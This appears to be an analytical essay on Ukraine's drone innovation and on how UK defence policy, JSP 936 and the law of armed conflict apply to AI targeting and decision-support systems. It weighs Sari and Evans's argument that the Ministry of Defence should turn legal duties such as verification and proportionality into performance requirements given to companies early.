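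The state also enabled much of the innovation at the front. Brave1, a government programme, supports companies from development through to procurement. Military units earn credits for results such as destroying enemy equipment and spend them on the systems they want, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire* explains. Officials, however, decide which results earn credits. A scheme like this probably favours units that already have good drones and plenty of visible targets, and it may undervalue work that destroys nothing, such as reconnaissance or evacuating the wounded.

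Ukraine's military leaders also organised drone warfare from above. *Winning Time* (Honcharuk, 2026) begins with the choice they faced in late 2023 over whether to create a separate branch for unmanned systems, which they did. Front-line soldiers can come up with useful ideas, such as attaching a grenade to a quadcopter, but turning those ideas into innovation across the whole force takes commanders with authority over money, training and units.

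KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) puts the output of unmanned aircraft in 2025 at $6.3 billion, up 127% in a year. Output of unmanned ground vehicles, used mostly to carry supplies and evacuate casualties, grew sixfold but reached only $252 million. These figures measure production rather than innovation, and they undercount the activity most relevant to the argument about users because they leave out what brigades make for themselves.

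*Exploring Military UAV Innovation Strategies* (Chen 2026) compares Ukraine's civilian-driven model with the state-led model of the United States and finds that each suits different conditions. According to the paper, a country sustains its advantage if its institutions can change faster than the enemy can adapt. That speed is a better test than whether an idea came from a soldier or a ministry, since a brilliant modification is worth little if the enemy can jam it the following month.

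### Drones with pilots and drones with AI

Most of this evidence is about drones that people fly. The common first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target. Matlack and Gill (2026) report an estimate that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. Even if that is too high, these drones still need their operators.

Jamming breaks the radio link between the pilot and the drone. Ukrainian forces get round this either by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control, or by letting software guide the drone over the last stretch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes this "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement and from swarms that act together. If a pilot has chosen a truck and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone is not an autonomous weapon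 system, because it has not selected a target. It would be one if the software were allowed to pick another truck after losing the first.

The number of drones that Ukraine builds or flies doesn't measure how far AI has taken over. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, Noah Sylvia argues that AI and automation have contributed less to Ukraine's successes than connecting systems and data under a strong authority. This also goes against the simplest version of innovation from below, because units that each choose their own software will have trouble sharing what they see.

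Writers also disagree about whether Ukraine's speed overturns older theory. The political scientist Stephen Rosen held that armed forces usually need peacetime to make major changes. A contributor to Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Rosen was describing the limits of slow, centralised militaries before digital technology, and that Ukraine shows those limits "no longer apply". The Australian Army Research Centre similarly calls the pace of development a structural shift rather than a temporary effect of the war. One country fighting for its survival is weak evidence for either claim, especially since Ukraine could start with commercial drones that others had spent years developing.

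Robert Tollast gives a recent counterexample in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*. Ukraine developed its cheap interceptor drones through rapid improvement, but Russia's small jet-powered cruise missiles outpaced them. Tollast concludes that speed ultimately depends on engineering capability a country has built up over years. A workshop near the front can modify a quadcopter but is unlikely to develop a jet engine.

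## Who must make British military AI lawful?

Private companies now design much of the AI that armed forces use, often starting before any government has ordered it. The law of armed conflict binds states and the people who fight for them far more directly than it binds the companies. Sari and Evans argue that the British Ministry of Defence therefore has to work out what the law requires of military AI and tell the companies early. Otherwise it may wait and pay for systems it cannot lawfully use. Sari is a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, and Evans has led AI development in the public and private sectors.

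### The law and the ministry's guidance

The law of armed conflict comes from custom and treaties, mainly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions, such as checking what they are about to attack. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

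These rules don't mention AI, but they apply whatever technology an army uses. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a UN resolution affirming that international law covers military AI, with two against and five abstentions. The disagreement is about what the rules require in particular cases. The states that drafted the rules kept them general on purpose, because war is unpredictable. For example, an army must normally give "effective" advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, but the treaty doesn't define "effective". An officer can apply that standard with common sense, but a programmer needs a more exact one.

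The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its section on legal and ethical considerations has 47 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The paragraphs on ethics explain five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Those on law state that the ministry always seeks to obey the law, and that project teams must take legal advice and inform the relevant people of any legal controls on a system's use.

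Counting paragraphs is a crude test, and some of the ethical principles also have legal content, as Liivoja (2025) finds for several principles of this kind in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, where that content is substantial. JSP 936 requires teams to set performance targets and show that the AI meets them. But it doesn't connect those targets to any legal standard, so a team could follow every rule in it and still not know how accurate a targeting system has to be.

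In one respect the ethical guidance goes further than the law. Human-centricity means assessing a system's effects on everyone, including "targets of military action", and making those effects as positive as possible. The law allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants who are still fighting. Sari and Evans ask whether doing so with the help of AI now needs an extra ethical justification. Another paragraph of JSP 936 separates harmful effects from intended military effects, which suggests that it doesn't need one, but the wording is unclear enough that a company designing a targeting system could reasonably be confused.

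### A strike expected to harm no civilians

Sari and Evans apply the law to a training card produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency. In *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a commander orders a time-sensitive strike on the recommendation of an AI decision-support system. The system's data on civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian casualties. The card doesn't specify the target or what the commander expected, so Sari and Evans consider two possibilities.

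Suppose first that the system reported no civilians nearby, the commander believed it, and civilians died. The proportionality rule doesn't apply, because it covers only harm the attackers expected. German federal prosecutors took this view in 2010 when they investigated a colonel over an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan. A commander must still do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A headquarters choosing targets days ahead can check far more than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

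One way to meet this duty is to rely on a system that can itself verify targets to the legal standard. Its designers would have to turn the law into something a computer can process, including a figure for how certain the system must be. Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

The choice of threshold greatly affects the risk to civilians. If a system gives a building a 0.81 probability of being empty, and its probabilities are accurate, about 19 of every 100 buildings with that score will have someone inside. At 0.98, about 2 will. An army with a threshold of 0.72 would accept both scores, but a threshold of 0.98 would exclude the first. No single threshold would suit both the headquarters and the patrol, and nobody can list every situation in advance. Human commanders face the same vagueness, but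 they have never had to write down a number before the battle. Better AI could make the probabilities more accurate, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

The difficulty also depends on the task. Sari and Evans think a system should be able to identify civilians relatively easily, because civilian status is simple in law and rarely changes. Finding the civilians can still be hard, and the system on the card got this wrong. Selecting people to attack is harder in law as well, because a combatant who surrenders gains protection at once and the system would have to detect the surrender.

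Even with a capable system, the commander must consider other information that is reasonably available, and people must keep checking that the system still works as conditions change. Commanders can rely on the work of those who developed, tested and reviewed the system, and don't have to test it personally.

The other way is to check the output by hand. With many AI systems, staff cannot see how the system reached its conclusion, so they might have to collect and reassess all the available intelligence themselves. Sari and Evans object that this slows targeting to human speed again and calls into question the point of having the system. The ministry is spending more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" meant to speed up targeting decisions.

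This objection goes a little too far, because finding one suspicious building among ten thousand takes much longer than checking it once someone has pointed it out. Software that only suggests where to look can therefore still save a lot of work, though it saves less when it suggests targets faster than the staff can check them. Staff could also skip the check under JSP 936, which only recommends that an expert review the output when AI supports risky decisions.

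A commander who has no good reason to trust the system and doesn't check its output breaks the duty to verify. Sari and Evans compare this to flipping a coin and add that the attack might also be indiscriminate, which is a separate violation. The comparison understates the accuracy of a system that is right 95 times in 100, but a commander who doesn't know how accurate the system is can't use its accuracy as a defence.

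*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a similar case from the Iran war, in which an American strike allegedly hit a school because of out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If that is what happened, much would depend on whether they could feasibly have found out that the data was old.

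### A strike expected to harm some civilians

If the commander expected some civilian deaths but thought them proportionate because the system's estimate was too low, two further duties apply. One requires attackers to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. According to Sari and Evans, this duty covers the choice of bomb but not the choice to use the AI system, which only gives advice.

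Commanders must also refrain from an attack if they expect excessive harm. This proportionality rule requires them to compare things that have no common unit, such as the lives of a family and the destruction of an ammunition store. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the commander reasonably expected. If a well-tested system predicted two deaths and all the other intelligence supported that prediction, the strike may have been lawful even if thirty people died. It was probably unlawful if the commander ignored drone video of a crowd outside the building.

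The commander again has to choose between relying on the system and checking its work, but relying on it is much harder to justify when the system itself assesses proportionality. Sari and Evans think that unless there is reason for "absolute confidence" in that assessment, the commander must at least understand, review and accept the exact factual and legal reasoning behind it. Few current systems could provide that reasoning reliably.

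They also describe a more modest arrangement, in which the machine estimates how many civilians the attack would affect and leaves the weighing to the commander. That estimate would still have to meet the legal standard of certainty, so someone would again have to choose a number. Alternatively, the staff can review everything by hand. If they make reasonable use of the available information, an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't make the attack unlawful, even when the result is terrible.

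On the card, the system did not highlight uncertainties or explain its recommendation. Sari and Evans conclude that the commander "almost certainly" broke the law, whereas the card calls the result a "tragic outcome". They are right that poor design doesn't excuse a commander, but their verdict is more confident than the facts allow. The strike was time-sensitive, which limited what was feasible, and the card doesn't describe what else the commander checked. It does suggest that a warning might have led the commander to seek more intelligence, so perhaps there was time.

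### Must a human judge whether an attack is lawful?

Some lawyers would reject the option of relying on the machine because they think humans must always determine whether an attack is lawful. Sari and Evans attribute this view to the International Committee of the Red Cross. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) similarly argue that decision-support systems can inform human judgment but cannot replace it, because commanders remain responsible.

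Sari and Evans reply that people may let machines answer factual and legal questions unless a rule expressly or implicitly forbids it. For them, people and machines together must meet the legal standard. They also doubt that anyone can separate supporting a judgment from replacing it. If a commander decides that no civilians are present because the screen shows none, the machine has arguably done both.

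Responsibility alone doesn't justify the stricter view. A commander is responsible for a strike based on a staff officer's estimate, but nobody expects the commander to redo the estimate. The stricter view is more convincing for proportionality. The rule requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to weigh human lives against military gain. Arguably, the duty includes doing the weighing oneself, so a person who accepts a machine's answer has not fulfilled it.

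At present the two sides would usually want the same thing in practice, because Sari and Evans require the commander to understand and accept the machine's reasoning on proportionality. They would disagree over a future system that had proved more accurate than human officers. That disagreement is about what the law permits, so no test of performance could resolve it, whereas Johnson's claim that machines cannot replace command judgment was partly about what machines can do.

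British policy is stricter than the law as Sari and Evans read it. JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context, but Sari and Evans find little or no public guidance on how much involvement a particular use needs.

### Why legal review can come too late

The Geneva Conventions require states to respect them and to "ensure respect" for them. Britain holds that it must ensure respect by everyone within its jurisdiction, though not by other states. This duty seems to cover British AI companies, but it has little effect on what they design, because designing a system that nobody could lawfully use does not itself break the law of armed conflict.

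Other rules reach companies indirectly. The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime to help someone commit a grave breach, such as knowingly launching an attack that will cause excessive civilian harm. The government can also refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use a system for serious violations. But these rules concern how a system is used, after the company has finished designing it.

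Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is meant to identify legal problems earlier. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. In traditional procurement, the ministry writes the requirements, and the first review takes place when it commits money to development. Many AI companies instead build a product with private investment and then look for a military customer. The American company Anduril advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". Article 36 doesn't apply while such a company works independently of government.

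The German company Helsing's products show both weaknesses of these reviews. Its HX-2 strike drone is a weapon, so Britain would have to review it before adopting it, but by then the design might be nearly finished. Its Altra platform is a decision-support system that only gives advice, so it may not need an Article 36 review. Yet the strike on the training card shows how such software can contribute to an unlawful attack.

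Assaad and Dorsey add that a single review can go out of date, because machine-learning models can change after deployment and users find new purposes for them. The American system Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators later used it for targeting. They also think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal review, because the main problem was how the military used them. Earlier reviews, which Sari and Evans favour, would not fix problems with how a system is used.

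If a late review finds a serious problem, the ministry can redesign the system, restrict its use or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that it will be tempted to stretch the law instead, especially if the armed forces need the system urgently and the ministry has already spent the money. Their prediction is plausible, but they give no example of a British system that has run into this trouble.

### What the ministry should do

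Sari and Evans want the ministry to treat law and ethics as separate subjects and to decide what it thinks the law requires for particular uses of AI. It should then turn those conclusions into performance requirements that engineers can use, and give them to companies before the main design decisions. Smaller companies need this most, since many have no lawyers, let alone specialists in the law of armed conflict.

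They also criticise JSP 936 for telling companies to obtain their own legal advice. The full sentence refers to the legal framework for developing the product, "including in respect to the use of data and intellectual property". A related card, *The UK's AI Principles*, has the same emphasis. Both probably mean the companies' ordinary legal duties, so the ministry may not be asking them to interpret the law of war on its behalf. It is still unclear who will explain that law to them.

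JSP 936 requires the ministry's own teams to take legal advice at the start of an AI project. That is early enough for a system the ministry orders, but too late for one a company has already built.

A legal team in the ministry, formerly part of Defence Futures, carries out Article 36 reviews and informally advises some project teams beforehand. Sari and Evans want it to advise industry too, including companies new to defence, and to have enough staff to do so. This would put the expertise in one place, but the team might later have to review designs it had helped to shape. Giving the two jobs to different lawyers would reduce that problem.

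The ministry may yet supply some of the missing guidance. It is revising its manual on the law of armed conflict and intends to cover AI. It has also published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, the second part of JSP 936, but the section on legal governance was still unpublished on 21 May 2026. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary on the handbook, describes the handbook's legal, ethical and governance content as still in development. If either document sets performance requirements for particular uses, Sari and Evans's main criticism will be much weaker.

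### How far to trust the suppliers

In May 2026, Bruun and Goussac, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned on the Red Cross's law and policy blog that states might rely too much on companies to make military AI "lawful by design". States remain legally responsible regardless, and few companies advertise any expertise in the law of armed conflict. Even a good design can't guarantee lawful use, because soldiers may use the system in a place it wasn't built for or without understanding its limits.

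Sari and Evans agree with most of this, and insist that only the state can decide what its obligations are. The warning still exposes a weak point in their proposal, which lets commanders rely on other people's assurance that a system works. If that assurance comes from the company selling the system, the commander is trusting a sales claim. Bruun and Goussac want states to be able to test suppliers' claims independently and to write contracts that make companies disclose legally relevant information. Sari and Evans say much less about testing, although their proposal needs it, because a requirement of 0.98 is useless if nobody outside the company can measure whether the system meets it.

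The reliance continues after the ministry buys the system. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use. An update during a war could change how a system identifies targets, and the staff might have to ask the supplier what had changed.

Cole and Wilkinson point out that Britain also depends heavily on American technology. Its duty to ensure respect for the law within its own jurisdiction gives it little control over design work done in the United States. It can influence that work mainly as a customer, through the terms of its contracts. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and for openness about how the armed forces use AI.

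Sari and Evans worry about companies that pay too little attention to the limits on their customers, but in a 2026 dispute in the United States, the company itself asked for limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

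Under a partnership signed in August 2026, Britain will be able to train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. Real data should help with the shortage that Sari and Evans describe, but a system trained on the Ukrainian front could still misjudge how civilians move in another country. To find out whether it does, the ministry would have to compare the system's predictions with the number of civilians its strikes actually harmed. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, it could keep using a system that regularly underestimates civilian deaths and never discover the error.
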